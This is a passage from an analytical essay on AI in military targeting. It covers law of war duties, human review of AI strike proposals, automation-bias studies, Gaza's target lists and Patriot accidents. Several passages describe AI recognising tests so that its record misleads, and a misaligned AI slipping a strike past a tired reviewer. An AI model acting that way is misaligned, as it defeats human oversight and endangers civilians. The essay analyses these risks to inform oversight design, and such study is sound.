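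The two sides therefore agree on more than their slogans suggest. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The two sides disagree about how far ahead, and how generally, a person can make the legal judgment. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. This matters little when the targets are missiles over empty sea, but when they are buildings in a town, the commander would have to judge proportionality before knowing who lives near the target.

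The manual's position is hard to apply in such cases. If the law binds people, some person must be able to carry out the duty, and a commander cannot weigh deaths she cannot foresee. She could exercise human judgment by setting limits in advance, such as "no strike expected to kill more than two civilians". But such a limit would treat a minor supply depot and the headquarters directing the missiles as equally valuable unless she wrote a separate limit for each. An AI that adjusted the limits itself would be making the proportionality judgment.

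### When a human signs for every strike

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, by the philosopher Davidovic (2026), raises a problem that remains even when a human approves every attack. The kill chain is the process from finding a target to striking it. The paper is about AI agents that combine battlefield data and manage operations. These agents are built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and they decide when they have enough evidence and when to consult a human. They also interpret their orders, divide a commander's goal into smaller ones and reorder them as events change.

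Davidovic's examples show why these abilities are useful. A commander could say that a hostage may be on one of several trucks, and the agent could search every camera feed for a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes. It could also remember that tree shade once made an enemy vehicle look a different colour, and so accept a lower confidence level in similar conditions. An officer who saw the agent treat two apparently identical cases differently wouldn't know whether it had made a mistake or remembered something relevant.

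Davidovic proposes, as a minimum test, that human judgment should be part of the explanation for why a strike happened. She compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect owns the right type of gun and that someone resembling him was near the scene, but leaves out his video-supported alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's omission is most of the explanation for the wrongful charge. If the coastal AI does not mention the families from the bombed village, the commander who approves the strike is in much the same position.

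Davidovic's argument is fairly strong for agents whose selections nobody can reconstruct, and weaker for a planned strike that analysts have had two days to check. A military lawyer could object that staff officers have always filtered information for commanders, and nobody thinks this removed human judgment from war. The comparison with the prosecutor even seems to support the objection, because a human left out the alibi. But investigators can question a police officer and punish him for hiding evidence. They may be unable to find out why an AI left something out, and perhaps nobody chose to omit it.

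Davidovic also doubts that supervision would solve the problem. The agent makes too many decisions for a person to follow in real time, so another AI would have to monitor it. The human would then be judging whether the monitoring works, instead of whether the customs office is a lawful target. Davidovic doesn't think human judgment during development and testing is enough either, since the agent can rewrite its plan after deployment.

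Davidovic limits the conclusion to a subset of agents and says it is unclear how widely armed forces use them. She considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, parts of the software that the language model cannot reinterpret, and less reliance on a final human signature, which she calls "little more than window-dressing" in these cases. A lawyer who accepted her argument would have reason to object even to an AI that proposes each strike for an officer's approval. Under the manual, a lawyer would usually be satisfied if the officer acted reasonably on the information available.

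### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

A serious legal argument for delegation starts from the duty to minimise civilian harm, which applies to the choice of means and methods. Suppose human teams pick the wrong building in 4% of strikes and the AI does so in 1%. Over 500 strikes, the human teams would hit 20 wrong buildings and the AI would hit five. A commander who insisted on using human teams would need a good reason to accept the 15 additional mistakes. On this view, a military lawyer might one day have to object to a decision not to use the AI.

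This argument works well when accuracy is clearly defined and testers can measure it under wartime conditions, as with identifying missiles. It is weaker for proportionality, where there is no agreed answer to measure against. It also assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. If the AI lets the command strike 5,000 targets in the time people would need for 500, a 1% error rate means 50 strikes on the wrong building, more than the humans would have made. Each extra attack also needs its own justification, because the law applies to individual attacks and not to an average.

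Accuracy also doesn't show that the AI is aligned. An army could keep much of the benefit by having the AI find targets and a person judge whether to attack them, as long as the person doesn't automatically approve every target it finds.

### The talks in Geneva

A new treaty could settle some of this. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. The ICRC notes that in 2023 the convention's expert group agreed that control is needed to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a set of possible treaty elements by consensus. Austria's delegate welcomed this but complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone. In August the ICRC had called the draft's requirements for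 predictability and reliability essential, but American and Russian diplomats reportedly got requirements of this kind removed.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Campaigners wanted it to approve a one-year negotiation of a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that early on 21 November the parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The experts can recommend whether the result should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The resistance came mainly from Russia, the United States and Israel, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) ("ICRC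 regrets lack of consensus to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons"). The convention works by consensus, so any one of these countries can block a treaty there.

Military lawyers will therefore probably have to rely on existing law until at least 2028. In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations, so some of them might write a treaty elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not bind them without their consent either.

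A treaty might also fail to cover AI that plans campaigns. The expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Like the Pentagon's definition, this description doesn't clearly cover an AI planner when an officer approves each launch. In its statement after the conference, the ICRC did warn of a danger closer to misalignment, that AI systems were showing the potential to act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them.

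### Would the commander be liable?

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for some crimes by their subordinates, generally when they knew or should have known about the crime and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. The "should have known" wording comes from the statute of the International Criminal Court. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, the test is whether superiors knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or was going to commit the crime. The United States has ratified neither treaty, though its own law contains similar ideas.

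This doctrine fits AI badly because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime. An AI isn't a legal person and cannot be convicted. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of an "accountability gap" in which legal and moral responsibility diverge. They add that unexpected behaviour could corrupt a battle-management system's pursuit of its goals and make its targeting inaccurate.

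A prosecutor would therefore look at the commander's decision to use the AI. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, such as knowing that an attack will cause excessive civilian deaths. Some international judges have also accepted recklessness, meaning that the accused knowingly took an unjustified risk. Suppose the coastal AI destroys the block of flats instead of the customs office. The commander would say that senior officials approved the system, lawyers reviewed it and testers never saw this failure. That defence is easier to make when less is known about how the AI fails.

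The prosecutor could reply that the commander knew nobody had verified the AI. If the test file recorded that the AI could recognise tests, she had reason to doubt its good record. This reply is much stronger after a second bad strike, or if nobody was watching the system. The *Law of War Manual* supports it by saying that precautions may matter more when a weapon has more sophisticated autonomous functions, and mentions monitoring the weapon or building it to switch off after a set time.

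In practice, the commander would probably have more legal protection than legal risk, at least after the first disaster. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. Its investigators blamed human and equipment errors, and said the attack was not a war crime because the crew did not know they were attacking a hospital. A commander who relied on an officially approved AI could make a similar argument.

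A commander might still refuse to delegate because of her conscience, her career or her trust in the people who would otherwise do the job. But fear of prosecution is a weaker reason to refuse than the phrase "command responsibility" suggests. The state's continuing responsibility for unlawful attacks by its forces might worry a minister, but it wouldn't put the commander in prison.

### How well a legal objection would hold

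An American commander may overrule a legal officer's advice on a strike. A negative weapons review is harder to ignore, because Pentagon policy requires the review before fielding a weapon. Both checks depend on lawyers who are willing to say no to their superiors.

In February 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth moved to replace the top uniformed lawyers of the army, navy and air force, saying he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not exist to be roadblocks. Later that year he approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. Federal law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with the independent legal advice of the services' top lawyers, and there is no public evidence that a weapons reviewer has changed an opinion because of the dismissals. Still, pressure matters most when the law is unclear, because a lawyer reviewing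 the coastal AI could then approve it by resolving her doubts in its favour.

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 puts some of that pressure in writing. It sets the 10-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons and, according to ExecutiveGov, spares equipment that is not a weapon, such as passive sensors, from extensive review. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that officials must treat delays as operational risks. Ten days may be plenty for reviewing a net or a jammer, since lawyers know how such devices work, but it would be very short for an AI that selects targets. A similar exemption for non-weapons could let planning software through with hardly any legal scrutiny. So far the memorandum covers only counter-drone systems.

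Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, the services must now send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. The task force exists to get these weapons into use, though routing reviews through its adviser does not by itself let it decide them. Vincent does not list the 10-day target among the changes. The 10 days begin only when the lawyers have the information they need, so a reviewer who found the test evidence inadequate could argue that the period had not begun. But officials must record any delay in approving a counter-drone system as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the same task force.

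## How commanders rely on machine advice, in experiments and in war

Suppose the lawyers allow the coastal command to use its AI only if an officer approves every strike. That condition protects people only if she rejects the bad strikes. She can err through automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when other evidence should have led her to reject it, or through algorithm aversion, which means rejecting the output even when it is better than the alternative.

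Deferring to machines and overruling them have both contributed to deaths, so a human who can reject a machine's advice is not automatically a safeguard. The Patriot missile accidents of 2003 killed three airmen, and *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) blames the accidents partly on an established practice of defaulting to automatic settings. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

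### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They had emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and those who took part earned a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same experiment in 2022.

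Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it was friendly or enemy, judging by the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then five easier real rounds and five harder ones. In eight rounds out of nine, on average, an adviser then gave an answer, and the participant could keep or change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that its testing and training were still going on. Whatever the description, they randomly set the advice to be right half the time.

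| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, all advisers | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer, fully tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
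| Did not follow correct AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

The switching rates above come from the paper's text. Its summary tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy between the two sources. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did.

The cadets were also less than half as likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, attitudes to it, age and sex. For the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, their model predicts that a cadet would follow it 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and a member of the public 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%).

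Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. Other factors could also explain it. The public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce, and a person who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The public also answered three years earlier, when far fewer people had used AI chatbots, and 57% of them were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. The adjustments account for some of these factors, but they can't remove every difference between a West Point class and young people in nine countries.

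The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as fully tested as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and an army would certainly want its officers to respond this way. But the two advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets were relying on a claim about testing that had no bearing on accuracy, and they had no way of knowing that. A commander would be in the same position if a supplier told her that its AI had passed thousands of trials, and the AI had recognised most of them as trials.

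The result on aversion is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues count participants as averse if they didn't follow correct AI advice, and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four-ninths of those rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 524. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include nearly every such round, even those in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI give the same answer and stuck with it would count as averse, and the 44% would be very weak evidence about whether cadets distrust machines.

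### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's larger experiment, which had 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. (Horowitz ran the Pentagon office responsible for Directive 3000.09.) To study how a person's background in AI affects their reliance on it, they combined quiz answers, familiarity with the subject and experience of using or programming software into one score.

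People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little think they understand it, and those who know a lot have also learned where it goes wrong.

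If that is right, a half-day introduction to the coastal AI could make officers more inclined to follow it than no introduction would. However, the experiment compared different people at one moment and didn't train anybody. The 16% also comes from a curve fitted to a sample with few experts, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly. And this part of the study counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more bias.

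Confidence also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. People were also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch in harder rounds. People who already distrusted AI paid little attention to whether the algorithm had finished its testing, while people with above-average trust followed the fully tested one noticeably more. A good test record may therefore do least to persuade officers who already distrust AI.

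### What senior officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed people much closer to real command. In October 2023 he gave officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges nine scenarios each (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). In every scenario, the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary. He randomly varied nine features, including the AI's purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians died, how many soldiers it saved and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to run from 0 to 1.

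Average trust was 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. It was lower still when a fully autonomous AI carried out strikes. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Greater precision raised trust from 0.59 at the lowest level offered to 0.70 at the highest, and international regulation also raised it. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 in the scenarios with the most deaths. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no real difference.

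These results partly support the view that officers are wary of full autonomy. Their average score was still above the scale's midpoint of 0.5, so they leaned slightly towards trusting a fully autonomous system. Lushenko also defines trust as an expectation that a technology will reliably perform as expected, which covers reliability but not alignment. No scenario mentioned an AI that might have aims of its own, so we can't infer from the survey how officers would react to one.

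The survey sample was small. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's own summary, puts it at nearly 100 officers and says that they do not represent the US military as a whole. He later gave the survey to almost 500 university students training to become officers. The students trusted AI more than the officers did and were more willing to work with a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. This seems inconsistent with the caution of the West Point cadets, although the survey measured what people said, while the cadet study measured what they did with a picture of an aircraft.

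Officers who distrust an AI may still give it authority. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve systems they don't trust, which he calls a serious problem. Approval can still be rational for a commander who distrusts the AI but expects to lose without it, or who has orders to use it.

The conditions in all of these studies were very different from those facing the coastal command. Most of the participants had never commanded anyone, nobody could die, and the adviser in the aircraft experiments was no better than chance. No participant had spent six weeks with a machine that was right about almost everything. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies.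 A superhuman adviser would have a better record than any in those studies, so the experiments probably understate how much officers would rely on it.

The advice in the experiments was also a single sentence. A modern language model can explain its recommendation, answer objections and offer a revised plan. Public Citizen reports that Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in 2023 that people have a "natural proclivity to believe things that speak authoritatively", and that this made him afraid.

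### When approval becomes a signature

An officer might also stop checking because she lacks time, not only because of bias. Ten reviewers working 12-hour shifts without breaks have 7,200 minutes between them. If the AI proposes 1,000 targets, they have 7.2 minutes for each, enough for a reviewer to look at the images, compare the location with a list of protected sites and ask a colleague about something odd. If it proposes 10,000, a reviewer has 43 seconds to read the AI's summary of each target and decide whether it sounds right.

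These are averages, and a sensible command would spend more time on the harder proposals. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 proposals concern missiles over empty sea, and a reviewer can approve each in ten seconds. That takes 1,500 minutes and leaves 5.7 minutes for each of the other 1,000. But with 10,000 proposals a day, the AI will have to sort the easy ones from the hard ones before anyone has studied them, and a building it labels "easy" will get only ten seconds of review.

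A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that humans are rubber-stamping, though critics often cite it as proof. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are bad, *d* the share of bad proposals that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of good proposals that she rejects by mistake. She approves a share of (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *d*), so very different reviewers can have the same approval rate.

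| Out of 1,000 proposals | Bad proposals | Bad ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Approval rate | Bad strikes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, careful reviewer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| Weaker AI, tired reviewer | 50 | 10 | 0 | 99% | 40 |
| Poor AI, reviewer rejecting at random | 100 | 1 | 9 | 99% | 99 |

To tell these reviewers apart, a command has to measure *d*, and one way is to plant errors. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto baggage screeners' X-ray screens. The coastal command could add 20 false targets a day to the queue, block them from reaching a launcher, and count how many its officers reject. It could also log whether officers open the underlying evidence before they approve a target.

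Planted errors work only if people can recognise the real ones. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in AI safety audits quoted in AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, argues that no human could sift through thousands of data points to find out whether a model's conclusion from them was wrong. Testers can plant an error such as a school marked as a barracks, but not one that only a system cleverer than they are would make.

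A defender of the AI could reply that weaker checking is fine if the machine keeps improving, and as an argument about reliability this is hard to rebut. Suppose 5% of the AI's proposed strikes are bad and the officer catches 80% of those, so 10 bad strikes get through per 1,000 proposals. With a later version, only 0.5% of proposals are bad, but the officer relaxes and catches just 10% of them, so between four and five get through. Fewer people die by mistake, even though her checking has almost collapsed.

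An officer's catch rate on ordinary errors would tell the command very little about her chance of stopping a strike proposed by a misaligned AI. An unreliable AI's bad proposals are scattered more or less at random among the good ones, but an AI trying to start a war would pick its moment. It might put one launcher across the water into a batch of 300 real threats at the end of a shift. By then, the officer would have spent months learning that stopping strikes is a waste of time.

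### Target lists in Gaza

The war in Gaza was the first large-scale use of machine-made target lists. The Israeli army used two programs to recommend targets. Gospel mostly recommended buildings, and Lavender searched data on Gaza's population for suspected militants.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that early in the war officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm the person was a man. They also said the army knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time.

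If those figures are right, one officer could have checked the entire list in about 17 twelve-hour shifts. The check would have removed women whom the program had marked by mistake, but not men it had marked because they shared a name or an old telephone with a militant, which is the more likely kind of error. So a reviewer could have had an approval rate well below 100% without ever examining whether the approved men belonged to an armed group.

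The army denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Outside experts don't agree about what happened either. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argues that a person who approves a thousand recommendations a day is rubber-stamping them, and treats Israel as a documented case of this. Based on a later *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had agreed to accept.

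The two accounts are less opposed than they look. If commanders did decide that a certain score was good enough, that was a human decision, and people can be held to account for it. But they made it once, for thousands of men whose names they had not seen, and lowering the threshold by a few points would have added many more. The coastal command does something similar when it sets limits at midnight and lets the AI fire until six. A junior officer might still have approved each name, but the threshold would have largely determined the outcome before she started.

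### Maven and the war with Iran

The main American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the more than 2,000 people in the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Those numbers are a gain in efficiency, as supporters say, but some of the 2,000 people must have been checking each other's work. If 20 people handle the same number of targets, each is responsible for a hundred times as many and has far fewer colleagues to notice a mistake. Maven may do some of the checking better than the missing staff did, but testers would need to determine whether it does. A military that cut staff on the assumption that it does would find it hard to reverse the cut in the middle of a war.

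US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. Kahn and colleagues write that the system got information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days, and that this helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Anthropic's AI tools were also used in the operations, according to NDTV, although the company's chief executive maintained that the technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

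Central Command's claim of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours happens to match the example of 7.2 minutes per target, but nobody can work out the actual review time without knowing how many people reviewed the targets. Planners also usually prepare the targets for the first day of a campaign well in advance. The later weeks would be more revealing, because by then the prepared list has run down and planners have to find new targets.

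One strike from this war, often cited in arguments about AI, hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. The Bloomberg report that NDTV carried doesn't establish whether AI had any part in choosing or checking the target. US forces used AI widely in the campaign, but an old map or a human misreading could also have put the school on a target list. The strike shows how much depends on checking what stands next to a military site, but without evidence about how this target was chosen, it is impossible to tell who or what failed to check.

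More automation might even help with mistakes like this. Several targeting experts hope that software could compare every proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Each flag would give the reviewer a reason to stop and something specific to check, which is more useful than another confidence score.

The Pentagon announced a network of AI agents on 25 June 2026. It had already promised agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" in its January AI strategy, as quoted by Davidovic. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, also offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people command groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

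Plain-language orders change what the officer approves. Davidovic gives the example of an agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector, which changes its own priorities when a new radar track appears. At the coastal command, an AI ordered to protect the port might send most of the drones to watch an airfield to the north. Most of the targets it found would then be in the north, and nobody would have asked the officer approving the strikes whether to fight there.

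### Who is in control?

Davidovic concludes that agents of this kind can take over the judgment in a strike without any order that delegates it. For example, a headquarters might adopt the AI as an adviser and find that its advice is good. The number of proposals would then grow while the staff shrank. Officers would have to explain the delay when they rejected a proposal, but they usually wouldn't have to explain an approval. After a year, the approvals would no longer change what happens, although the command would still have a human in the loop on paper and no general, lawyer or minister would have agreed to anything new.

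Kahn and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the cadets. They think people with the right training can use AI advice safely, and that armed forces that want AI won't necessarily end up obeying flawed AI. The Pentagon goes further and says its commanders remain in charge of every decision. This describes who approves decisions, and it could be true of all three reviewers in the table above.

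The disagreement depends largely on whether the officer can check the advice against something other than the AI. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could compare the wings and tail with a printed guide. They excluded the harder rounds, in which one of the three features was completely hidden, because participants then had no sure way of telling good advice from bad. That was correct for their purposes, but an officer with a superhuman planner is always in that position. The experiment is fairly good evidence that trained people keep control when they can verify the advice, but it provides almost no evidence about what they do when they can't.

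Training also can't fix a bad procedure. Kahn and colleagues concede that well-trained individuals will still produce bad results if an army's standing orders direct staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies. The fault would lie with senior leaders. Such orders would also be a kind of delegation, though nobody would call them that. For example, an order to approve the AI's recommendations within 30 seconds unless something looks wrong gives the AI most of the authority.

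Both conclusions can therefore be true at the coastal command on the same night. An officer watching the radar can see an object flying towards the port at 800 kilometres an hour, so her approval of an interception is real. On the customs office across the water, she relies on evidence that the AI selected, so the value of her approval depends on how much time and raw material she has to question that evidence. When she decides whether to leave the port exposed, she can compare the AI's plan only with her own, which she already believes is worse.

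Some officers argue from experience that a person has to make the decision regardless. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, when Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. In the twentieth hour, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. The shots hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

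Ramos accepts that AI might have prevented this by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he still wants it only to inform the decision. He gives the example of a child crouching by a road in close combat, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers judge which by reading intent and context, whereas software compares patterns. He is less worried about using AI at high altitude and on the open sea, where there is little clutter. So he might well let the coastal AI shoot at missiles over the water but object to it choosing which buildings to hit in a town.

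A sceptic could say that Ramos's story supports the other side, since a human with excellent information used his judgment and shot his own men. Ramos's argument about context is also partly a prediction about what AI will be able to do, and such predictions have a poor record. His point about responsibility is stronger. He could say that the decision was his because he had weighed the reports himself and knew the men who sent them. An officer approving her nine-hundredth proposal of the day could also say that the decision was hers, but this would be true only in the legal sense.

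Ramos's account also contains a warning that he doesn't make explicit. All his sources supported the same wrong conclusion. An AI that merges radio intercepts, images and sensor data into one recommendation will usually present its commander with the same agreement, and she will have fewer ways to find out that it is false. Ramos learned of his mistake from a panicked radio call, but an officer who approves an AI's campaign plan might not learn of hers for weeks, and would probably have to ask the AI what had gone wrong.

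## Where armed forces have already authorised force in advance

Predelegation means authorising subordinates or machines in advance to use force when stated conditions are met. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, traces the American practice to Fido, a torpedo that from 1943 listened for German submarines and steered itself towards them (Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). Past decisions to predelegate are better evidence of how armed forces behave than surveys or wargames, because real crews faced the consequences.

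### Warships

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it detects an incoming object, calculates from its speed and course whether it threatens the ship, and fires without waiting for human approval. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers the last mile in about five seconds, so nobody could approve each burst. The gun's short range limits what it can hit, and the crew can turn the automatic mode off.

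Aegis controls a warship's longer-range missiles and can track more than 100 targets. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* describes it as automated "from detection to kill". A captain can require a human to make every launch decision or load rules that select which tracks to attack by speed, height or direction. In the most automatic setting, Aegis fires at whatever fits those rules unless somebody stops it. Some US warships without Aegis, including aircraft carriers, have similar software. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a page of training material, describes a ship self-defence system that can recommend when to shoot or, in automatic mode, shoot by itself. Warship captains have therefore had the coastal command's choice between approval and veto for decades.

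Navies based their confidence on firing trials against target drones, and there have been few accidents since. In 1991 the Phalanx on USS Jarrett fired at radar-reflecting chaff released by the battleship Missouri and hit the Missouri with several rounds. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American plane towing a practice target, though both crew members survived. The worst loss came from leaving the gun on standby in 1987, when two Iraqi missiles hit USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. A navy comparing these cases would reasonably keep the automatic mode.

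But Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez in an interview recorded in October 2025 that forces haven't widely used such modes in conflicts. Good results also depend on the organisation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Navy's Aegis with the Army's Patriot and concludes that organisations can use the same technology very differently, depending on their doctrine, training and certification.

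### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a land-based missile battery with two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, thought this mode unsuitable for lower airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly. The Army at first agreed, and when it fielded Patriot in 1984 it told crews not to use automatic mode.

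Crews switched on Patriot's automatic mode in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to manage each interception. Outside scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, but the Army was confident in the system after the war. It later gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that by then a series of operational tests had shown the Army that the software misclassified aircraft, the flaw that would later kill three airmen. Developers didn't fully fix the problem, and the warnings didn't reach the training courses.

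On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. Patriot's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad, because they were based on missiles found worldwide rather than those Iraq had. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's signal, had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they shot the plane down. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified it as its path changed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that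 US Central Command found the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

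People approved the first of these mistakes. The safeguard added after the Tornado incident then created a new way to fire by accident, and the second mistake happened because an officer had forgotten, or never knew, what the system would do once its launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened their areas and none did any damage. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and US batteries mistakenly fired on two friendly aircraft. That is about one mistake per 20,000 sorties, which would beat the 1 in 10,000 standard used earlier for the coastal AI. But the US batteries fired on only 11 targets in total, so almost a fifth of their targets were friendly. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly,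 a large share of shots can be wrong even if the error rate per sortie is very low.

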